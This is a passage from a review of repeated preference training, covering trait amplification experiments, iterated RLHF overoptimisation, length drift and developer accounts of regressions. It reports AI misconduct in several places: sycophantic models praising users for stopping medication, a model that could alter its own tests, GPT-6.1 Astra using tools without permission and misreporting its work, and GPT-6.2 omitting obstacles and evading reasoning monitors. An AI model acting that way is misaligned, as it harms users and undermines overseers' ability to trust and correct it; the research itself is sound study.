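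The effect still occurs with weaker feedback. Suppose the exchange between the models preserves 90% of any change along the direction $(1, 2)$, in which the second trait counts double, and cancels changes at right angles to it. This loop settles. The selected captions push the models by $(1, -1)$, which has a small component opposite to $(1, 2)$. The feedback multiplies that component by ten, and the final change is $(-0.8, -4.6)$, so the models end up with less of the first trait even though people selected captions for it.

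Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with two image generators. One group of simulated users preferred warm colours and the other preferred cool ones. They increased the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This raised the model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in the setting where that share was much larger. Many of the extra images in that setting had been selected for cool colours, so the result is due in large part to conflicting preferences as well as to feedback.

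Their test with language models didn't produce a reversal. It used two copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, one summarising long articles and the other paraphrasing short texts. The copies were trained only on each other's data, with no real data. Each got better at handling the other's kind of text but barely changed at handling its own kind.

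## What happens in experiments that run several rounds?

Real training stops well short of the exact solutions in the theory, so whether errors grow depends on practical details such as how many pairs each round uses and which weights it starts from. Roe and colleagues, whose design the first section introduced, tested how much the starting weights matter.

### Seven traits and a 15-point threshold

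Roe and colleagues asked whether a tendency in one model grows stronger when later models train on its outputs. They gave models one of seven traits:

- *Bliss*: a mystical, effusive tone
- *Lucky*: superstitious optimism
- *Hopelessness*: despair about the model's own abilities
- *Sycophancy*: praise for whatever the user says
- *Misanthropy*: cynicism about human nature
- *Misalignment*: harmful advice, seeded with examples of reckless financial tips
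- *NVIDIA bear*: pessimism about Nvidia's shares

For each trait, they trained an initial model on a small set of examples to get a *seed model*. The seed model's outputs became training data for the next generation, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored every generation's responses to 12 prompts from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. With $s(M)$ for a model's average trait score, a run counted as amplification if

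$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15$$

The researchers chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. The definition is lenient because a single high score from the fourth generation onwards is enough, even if the trait then fades. But it also excludes any seed model that already scores above 85. In the experiments that trained by imitation, some seed models scored above 80, which left little room for growth.

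### Imitation rarely strengthens a trait

In the SFT experiments, each generation usually started from the initial model and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for personal advice. Most traits faded or stayed level. With enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 generations without growing.

A few settings did produce growth, but small changes to those settings removed it. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each generation trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth generation.

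Roe and colleagues also wanted to imitate pretraining on web text that earlier models had written. In what they call synthetic document fine-tuning, they gave models neutral opening lines, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and trained the next generation on the documents that followed. Of 270 runs across three traits and four models, 12 met the threshold: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. The clearest cases used 30 documents per generation. With 50, the traits stayed level or faded.

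The team then repeated selected SFT runs with new random seeds. Amplification appeared in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the seed model as well. The second figure may understate the risk of amplification, because many retrained seed models probably never acquired the trait, which left later generations with nothing to amplify. Small changes in the seed data can have a large effect, since going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the hopelessness score from about 5 to about 40. Most of the 43 cases involved hopelessness, which grew in 36 of 60 repeats, while the other traits grew in only 7 of 110.

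Carrying the weights forward made little difference to imitation. Hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats with carried weights and in 20 of 30 with restarts. A separate test of document training on a 4B model with carried weights showed no amplification.

### Preference training does, if the weights carry over

The DPO experiments gave a different result. The source-based labels always ranked the latest model's response above the initial model's, representing users who consistently prefer the most recent model. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, used each pair once, and tested four of the traits.

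When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Every lucky run with at least 80 pairs per cycle amplified the trait. The early generations scored about the same as the initial model, so later rounds built on a difference too small for the judge to detect. The sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data was also hard to see in the text, but it still carried over to the trained model.

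When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the lucky and misanthropy scores mostly stayed the same. They rose only with both a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset, and even then they stopped rising after the second cycle. The paper's conclusion that restarting "eliminates" amplification is therefore slightly too strong.

In another variant, the weights carried over, but the rejected responses came from the generation just before the one that wrote the chosen responses. This most closely matches what a developer would do if they assumed each version was better than the last. Lucky grew reliably in this variant too. Roe and colleagues explain that this should happen whenever the newer of the two models shows more of the trait, because DPO pushes the policy further in the direction of the last change.

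A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let $s_t$ be how far generation $t$ has moved from the initial model, measured for instance in the log-odds of a trait-like response. Training on source-based labels teaches the difference between the two sources, so suppose that one round moves the policy by $k$ times the gap between them. The three versions of the experiment then follow different rules:

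- Carried weights, initial model rejected: $s_{t+1} = s_t + k\,s_t$
- Restarted weights, initial model rejected: $s_{t+1} = k\,s_t$
- Carried weights, preceding generation rejected: $s_{t+1} = s_t + k\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$

If the seed model has $s = 1$ and the initial model has $s = 0$, four further rounds give these values:

| Version | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried weights, initial model rejected | 5.1 | 16 | 23.4 |
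| Restarted weights, initial model rejected | 0.06 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Carried weights, preceding generation rejected | 1.9 | 5 | 7.4 |

When each round restarts from the initial weights, the new model has to learn the whole trait from its predecessor's responses, so the trait fades unless one round transfers all of it. A model that continues from the previous round's weights keeps what it already learned and adds to it.

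The calculation also suggests that restarting protects a model only when each round of training is light. Exact training would give $k = 1/\beta$, which is at least 2.5 for every $\beta$ that Roe and colleagues tried, so restarted models would amplify the trait too. Most did not, presumably because a single pass over 160 pairs or fewer falls far short of the exact solution. More training per round should raise $k$, which fits the one exception. But a constant $k$ above 1 does not explain why growth stopped there after the second cycle, so the real process is evidently more complicated.

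### How amplified models write

Amplification often made the text less coherent. By the final generations, one lucky model trained with SFT had reached almost the maximum trait score by writing little except emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, since a harmful trait is less dangerous in a model that no longer works.

That protection failed in some of their own experiments. Sycophantic SFT models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out every credit card. Under DPO, coherence scores stayed fairly high as traits grew stronger, although sentences became much shorter on average by the fourth cycle. The bliss models ended up writing strings of brief reassurances.

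The team also estimated the branching factor, the average number of plausible next tokens a model has to choose from. In the lucky runs under DPO, the branching factor at first rose along with the trait. These models were not yet converging on the single response that the collapse theorems predict in the long run. The branching factor fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence also broke down.

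The four traits in the DPO experiments did not include sycophancy. The researchers name it as a natural candidate for amplification through user feedback, since people may consistently prefer agreeable answers. Its omission is unfortunate because DPO with weights carried over between rounds was the only setup in which traits grew reliably.

### Fresh labels for a reward model that has gone out of date

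Nobody compared responses in those DPO runs, so no new information could correct a bad trend. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label new responses in every round, and those labels are used to update the reward model before the policy trains again.

The new labels are meant to prevent *overoptimisation*, in which scores on a learned reward rise while true quality stalls or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the policy drifting away from the responses that the reward model was trained on. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model without new data, whereas iterated RLHF collects new labels. Repeated rounds also carry a risk, because the policy's responses influence how the next reward model changes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*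 (2026) analyses the form of collapse that this can cause.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well fresh labels work over four rounds. They replaced the human labellers with a *gold* reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The reward models that the policy trained against were 100 times smaller, at 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round had three steps:

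1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new small reward model learned from these choices.
3. PPO trained a policy for 6,000 steps to score well on the small reward model, with a very weak KL penalty.

The gold model then scored the policy's responses to 2,000 instructions that it had not trained on. The researchers repeated almost every version with eight random seeds.

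The first round showed severe overoptimisation. The policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. Later rounds showed much less overoptimisation at the same divergence, because the reward models had been trained on responses more like those the policy was producing. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

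### Keep all the data, discard the policy

Wolf and colleagues varied what each round takes from the earlier ones:

| What the round needs | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward model | Latest only; mean or minimum of all the scores; average of all the weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
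| Starting policy | Latest policy; a point between the last round's starting and final weights; SFT model | SFT model was most robust |

Pooling helped mainly because it gave the reward model more data to learn from. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset contained 4,000 pairs, while the other two options used 1,000. The fixed-size sample tests the value of old data separately from the size of the dataset, and it was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000 pairs. Wolf and colleagues connect the benefit of more data with an earlier finding that larger training sets make reward models harder to exploit.

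Pooling probably also works well with restarts because the reward model has to score a wide range of responses accurately. A restarted policy's responses are like the SFT model's at first and then become less like them. The pooled data contains responses from the SFT model and from every later policy, while the latest round's data covers only one stage of that change.

Pooling takes more computation because the reward model's training set grows with every round. Over four rounds, the model trains on a total of 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000. Pooling needs no additional labels, because it reuses ones the developer has already paid for.

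The choice of starting policy mattered even more when training went wrong. When both methods used fixed-size samples of old data, restarted policies improved in every round. Policies that continued training overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from weights between the initial and trained ones gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

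Restarting works because only a damaged policy's labelled responses carry over to the next round. These can even be useful, since the next reward model learns from them which tricks to penalise. But restarting also discards whatever the policy learned correctly. Each round repeats the optimisation from the beginning, so the final policy can improve only as much as one round allows. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interpolation might catch up after more rounds.

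Larger reward models narrowed some of these differences. When the reward models had 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round. However, both methods require PPO to run every reward model at once.

Restarting helped in both this experiment and Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, but for different reasons. In the DPO runs, restarting weakened a trait because each round had to transfer it again. In iterated RLHF, restarting removed the damage while fresh judgments corrected the reward model. A developer who restarts but still marks the newest model's response as better every time doesn't get that correction.

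Carrying weights forward from one round to the next isn't always harmful. Yuan and colleagues did this, as did Pang and colleagues, and both groups saw their main scores rise in every round they ran. Wolf and colleagues trained for long enough to overoptimise badly in the first round, and they recommend stopping earlier if the next round will build on the same policy. Their policy was also tiny by current standards, and their gold model is a learned reward that may have its own quirks. Even at this size, four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each version and seed.

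### Answers that keep getting longer

Some drift comes from the judge's preferences or the training loss, and length is the best-known example. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) first measured length growth in a single round of DPO. They kept the same prompts and the same reward model to rank responses, but replaced responses from a mixture of models with responses from Mistral 7B, the model they were training. Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval-2 grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Its win rate rose by 8.8 points, but its length-corrected win rate rose by only 2.9.

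They then split a fixed total number of pairs across different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave better scores and more stable training, but worsened the length problem. This is awkward for developers because the same procedure produced both the improvement and the drift.

Shen and colleagues suspect the cause is that a model's own responses are so similar to each other. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected responses scored 0.86 when one model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the original mixture. Similar responses are hard to rank correctly, but DPO still trains the model to separate them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether less similar responses would stop the growth.

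Their remedy changes how large a gap the loss demands. Let $s_\theta$ be the log of the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's under the policy, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity under the reference model. DPO compares $s_\theta$ with $s_{\text{ref}}$. The modified loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

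where $\alpha$ is a small positive number, between 0.03 and 0.07 in the tests of the full method. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, the policy has to widen the gap further. If it favours the rejected one, the loss demands less, so a doubtful label has less influence. AIPO also adds a term that raises the chosen response's probability, much as Pang and colleagues did.

Part of the effect is a hidden length penalty. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so the change gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one. The change did not control length with every model. AIPO's answers were slightly shorter than those of SPPO, another iterative method, with Llama 3 8B (1,977 characters against 2,066) but longer with Mistral 7B (2,423 against 2,163). For each comparison, the team reported the round with the highest win rate on one of the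 test benchmarks, so these results do not show what happens if training continues past that round.

Length has remained a problem since then. In 2025, Mutual-Taught deliberately chose short responses, and its answers still grew by 15%. But sentences got shorter in Roe and colleagues' bliss runs, so repeated training does not always make text longer. Whether text gets longer or shorter depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

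### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a solution can still reach the right answer by luck. Rao, Yu and colleagues studied how this affects four rounds of DPO in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). In their main comparison, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A solution that passed the check became the chosen response, and a randomly selected solution that failed became the rejected one.

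Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after the first round, but had fallen to 20.7% after the fourth.

The researchers blame solutions that pass by luck. Suppose the model solves a problem properly with probability $a$, and a wrong solution passes the check with probability $e$. The chance that a passing solution is actually wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}$$

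With $e = 5\%$, this is about 5% on a problem the model solves half the time, and 49% on one it solves 5% of the time. Drawing 16 solutions brings many of these hard problems into the training data, because the model is more likely to produce at least one passing solution.

As predicted, human graders rejected more of the passing solutions when a problem needed more attempts to produce both a pass and a failure. They rejected 28% when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models also graded the solutions. One found roughly half as many errors as the people did and the other about a quarter, so filtering training data with a model judge could miss many errors.

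PACE, a method proposed by Rao and colleagues, draws only two solutions. If one passes and the other fails, they form an ordinary pair. If both fail, the model receives one of its wrong solutions and the correct answer, and writes a corrected version. The correction becomes the chosen response only if its reasoning still leads to the right answer after the final answer is removed. PACE scored 19.8% after the first round and 22.2% after the fourth.

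The decline was only 0.8 points, and the evidence that large samples caused it is mixed. When every version trained on 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% whether DPO used 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions per problem. With Qwen3 4B, drawing 16 solutions gave the highest score of any method, 57.8%.

A test with deliberately wrong labels complicates the explanation further. For 20% of the problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer with 0 and ran all four rounds again:

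| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 solutions | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| DPO, 16 solutions | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The ranking after one round is the exact reverse of the ranking after four, so a developer who tested only one round would have picked the worst method. Lucky answers cannot explain why DPO with two solutions also did badly. It found a solution that matched a corrupted label only 4.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for 16 solutions, yet it finished well below the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training pairs, but that explanation seems insufficient because the corruption removed only 12% of the pairs, and the same method reached 21.7% with clean labels.

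### Four studies of averages

The human graders in Rao and colleagues' study judged individual solutions, but only to check the training labels. None of the four teams reported which prompts one generation handled well and a later one handled worse.

We can therefore infer little about negative flips from the fall from 21.5% to 20.7%. If we treat these averages as shares of one set of problems, the later rounds could have broken as few as 0.8% of all problems and fixed none. At the other extreme, they could have broken all 21.5% that the first-round model solved and fixed a different 20.7%. Shen and colleagues report win rates against a fixed opponent, average scores and average lengths, so their results have the same limitation.

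Roe and colleagues averaged trait scores over 12 prompts, so a rise of 15 points could mean a moderate change on every prompt or an extreme change on a few. The scores also measure how strong a trait is, so they do not show whether the advice became less useful.

Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the small reward model with the distribution from the gold model, rather than just the averages. This can show disagreement at the top of the scale, where the policy exploits mistakes, but not which responses the two models score differently. If the small model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the gold model scores them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite.

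With their setup, the researchers could count negative flips fairly easily. The gold model scored responses to the same 2,000 instructions throughout, so they could compare each instruction's scores across rounds. With several responses to each instruction, they could also separate lasting regressions from unlucky samples.

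## What has happened when developers retrained released models this way?

The models that developers have trained in rounds are larger than those in most of these experiments, but developers publish fewer details. Anthropic gave one of the first full accounts in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes training assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each step. The team used these choices for RLHF.

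The reward model became less reliable as responses improved. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models gave roughly similar scores for the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used in training gave higher scores. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because they had too few comparisons between very good responses.

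They therefore refreshed the data and the models about once a week. The latest policy wrote new responses, crowdworkers compared them, and the team added the comparisons to the earlier ones. The team then trained new reward models on the combined data, followed by new policies, instead of continuing to train the old ones. Pooling the data and restarting the policy were also the most robust choices in Wolf and colleagues' later tests. Because reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied, the team had crowdworkers talk to models from several rounds at once.

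Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. To test whether those differences explained the preference, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two policies. The first was trained using about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The second used the same number, drawn equally from the original data, responses selected by an early reward model, and the weekly rounds. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This is unusually direct evidence that newer data helps, though only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds. The comparison also measured only average helpfulness.

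New comparisons don't help if people are asked the wrong question. For harmful requests, the team had crowdworkers pick the *more* harmful response, to explore the models' weaknesses. The data contained examples of what to avoid, but none of a good reply that went beyond a refusal, so the policy became very good at refusing and less helpful than it could have been. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved this, and the team planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

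### Llama 2 gets worse at rhyming

Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches, about 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round, annotators compared responses from the latest versions to keep the reward model accurate as the chat model's responses changed (*Llama 2*, 2023).

The team trained the early versions by *rejection sampling*. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the team trained it to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. They trained RLHF-V3 only on samples from RLHF-V2. It improved overall but struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines, which the team noticed by reading its responses rather than by running a test. From then on, they also included the best samples from all the earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably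 improved performance, but gives no figures.

*Llama 2* treats the lost rhymes as forgetting, which rejection sampling can easily make worse. Suppose 20% of RLHF-V1's poems rhyme well, but only 2% of RLHF-V2's do. In a batch of ten samples, RLHF-V1 would produce at least one good rhyme 89% of the time, and RLHF-V2 only 18%. RLHF-V3 would then have few good rhymes to imitate, even with a perfect reward model. Bringing back the old samples restores those examples, much as FlipGuard's PPO version trains the policy on the old model's better responses.

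Other changes may have helped too. The reward model improved with each batch of comparisons, and after RLHF-V4 the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling. They didn't publish a comparison that changed only the samples.

Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was. Here is how often each of Meta's two reward models agreed with them on its own kind of comparison:

| Annotators' rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
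|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

For the overall averages to be this low, at least a third of the helpfulness comparisons and over half of the safety comparisons must have had one of the two weakest ratings. The reward models did little better than chance on pairs with the weakest rating. Comparisons between neighbouring generations probably include many such pairs. Meta adjusted the reward model's loss so that stronger annotator preferences required a larger gap in scores.

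### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with new human comparisons and new synthetic data from the latest models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained each round's reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the most recent batches, whose responses were closer to the policy's own output.

The team trained only on pairs where annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". Annotators could also edit the chosen response, which could make it better than anything the models had written.

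In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses shared formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, so the loss pushed the probability of these tokens both up and down. The team suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They left those tokens out of the loss and added a term like Pang and colleagues' to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

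Models generated most of Llama 3's training data, and in the early rounds the data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Roe and colleagues' lucky and hopeless models developed similar habits. Meta's team wrote rules to remove or rewrite such examples in Llama 3's data and limited how many contained phrases like "I'm sorry".

Using earlier models as judges caused a different problem. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded code examples for correctness and style, and the team at first kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores then fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The team restored the scores by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. So even a judge whose individual marks are reasonable can harm the next model if it changes which prompts that model learns from.

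The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, also gained nothing from training on code data it had generated, and sometimes got worse. The smaller 8B and 70B models did improve when trained on a larger model's data. To give the 405B model new information, the team had Llama 3 solve about a million programming problems and ran its code against tests. When a solution failed, the team gave the model the errors and had it try again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. This check is imperfect because the model also wrote the tests and could change them to fit its code.

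### The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. This update included changes to how the model used memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

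For example, suppose the original rewards score a flattering response 1 point below a frank one, and each of two changes raises the flattering response's score by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank response 0.4 ahead, but both together put the flattering response 0.2 ahead, so training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

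The user test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI's user tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, sycophancy raises both the reward in training and the score in the test, so a high win rate partly reflects sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

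The company also changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It said it would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This was a single update, so it doesn't show sycophancy growing over repeated rounds. OpenAI says existing models write some of its SFT responses, but it doesn't connect those responses to the sycophancy. The most likely cause is people's feedback, which can distort training even when no earlier model is used as a judge.

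### A habit that grew over several releases

A stranger fault did persist across releases. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which included an instruction to be playful.

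The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the reward signal for this personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

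OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the habit. The reward made the model mention goblins more often, some of its responses became SFT data, and training on them made goblin mentions even more likely. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

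Of the developers' accounts, this one is closest to the trait experiments. In those experiments, though, imitation alone rarely strengthened a trait, so the reward may have been the main cause here. OpenAI discovered the cause only after GPT-5.5's training had begun, and it did not report training a version without the goblin examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reused responses and the reward each contributed.

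OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI used the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, to tell the model not to mention goblins. Sycophancy, as in Olmo 3's preference data, is much harder to filter out than specific words, which are easy to search for.

### Newer models that did worse on safety tests

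Some regressions in 2026 were more serious. OpenAI publishes a *system card* with each major model, which includes the results of its safety tests. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, compares that model's results with those of earlier models. On a test of resistance to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, scores rose from 97.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 96.3% for GPT-5.5.

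The average scores allow a closer estimate of negative flips than usual here because GPT-5.4's score was almost perfect. If the score is the share of attacks that a model resisted, and both models faced the same attacks once, then between 3.5% and 3.7% of attacks were negative flips. GPT-5.4 had therefore resisted nearly every attack that succeeded against GPT-5.5. But thezvi points out that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the test measures, and that 99.8% is too high for a realistic test.

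Later models did not always get worse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training methods.

That same month, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within users' limits, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services without asking permission. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either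 point.

The improvement and the regression may have a common source, because a model that learns to push past obstacles may also act without permission. Digital Trends reports that Jain finds this balance hard to strike. None of the reports identifies preference data or responses from earlier models as a cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still had to investigate the root cause. It planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

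OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. In the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI also saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

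### Why it is hard to find the cause

To show that data from earlier models caused a regression, a developer would have to train the new model twice, with and without that data, and compare the results. Of these developers, Bai and colleagues came closest with their controlled comparison, but they were looking for improvement. Outsiders usually can't run the experiment. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which set out an open recipe for training in rounds, noted that the data, models and training details behind Llama 2 and Claude were not fully accessible.

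Developers also can't report regressions they don't find. Meta's team noticed the missing rhymes by reading poems. OpenAI first counted uses of the word "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include it in a check. A regression in a less noticeable skill could easily go unreported.

Even a direct comparison between two releases can mislead if the newer model behaves differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi therefore argues that similar scores on alignment tests probably mean that OpenAI is doing worse on alignment.

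## Can better pairs and labels keep repeated training stable?

A developer who can't trace a regression to its cause can still change the data the model learns from in each round. From late 2024, several teams changed how they built or labelled preference pairs because repeated training had stalled or started to lower scores.

### Asking a judge before rejecting the model's answer

SPIN marks the dataset's answer as chosen on every prompt. To check how often that is right, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, trained Zephyr 7B with SPIN and had GPT-4o-mini score the model's answers and the dataset's from 0 to 100. In each round, the model's answer scored at least as high on about 30% of prompts. This includes ties, so the share of prompts where the dataset's answer scored lower was somewhat smaller.

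Their method, DNPO, labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the chosen one, or the dataset's answer if the scores tie. The first round is ordinary SPIN, as a warm-up. Before each later round, the latest model answers the prompts again and GPT-4o-mini scores the new answers.

Some of the corrected labels are debatable. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The dataset's answer is a refusal on the grounds that the model cannot buy clothes, while Zephyr describes an imaginary blouse in a shade of blue that suits its skin tone. Yang and colleagues count the refusal as a misreading, which is fair, since the user probably wants a sample review. Another prompt quotes a wine advertisement that mentions a "stylish wooden box" and asks for a description of the box. The SPIN-trained model replies that it doesn't have the details. The DNPO-trained model makes up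 measurements and a felt lining. Yang and colleagues present this as the better answer, but a shopper would not want invented details.

A judge that scores detailed answers higher can therefore replace a correct label with a wrong one. SPIN already produced invented facts, such as its growth forecasts for Horsham, but it always marked the dataset's honest refusals as chosen.

### Too far apart or too alike?

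The second problem Yang and colleagues found was stagnation. After the first round of SPIN, the distribution of the answers' log-probabilities barely changed from one generation to the next. The researchers attribute this to the large gap in log-probability between the dataset's answers and the model's. They argue that if the model can already distinguish the two easily, the loss is small and training has little left to correct.

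Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, blame the opposite problem. In self-rewarding training, where one model writes and grades all the responses, its worst responses improve along with its best. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

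They connect this similarity to the DPO gradient, which determines how each pair changes the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is the pair's weight, which lies between 0 and 1. The bracket gives the direction of the update. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two responses, their theorem says that

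$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

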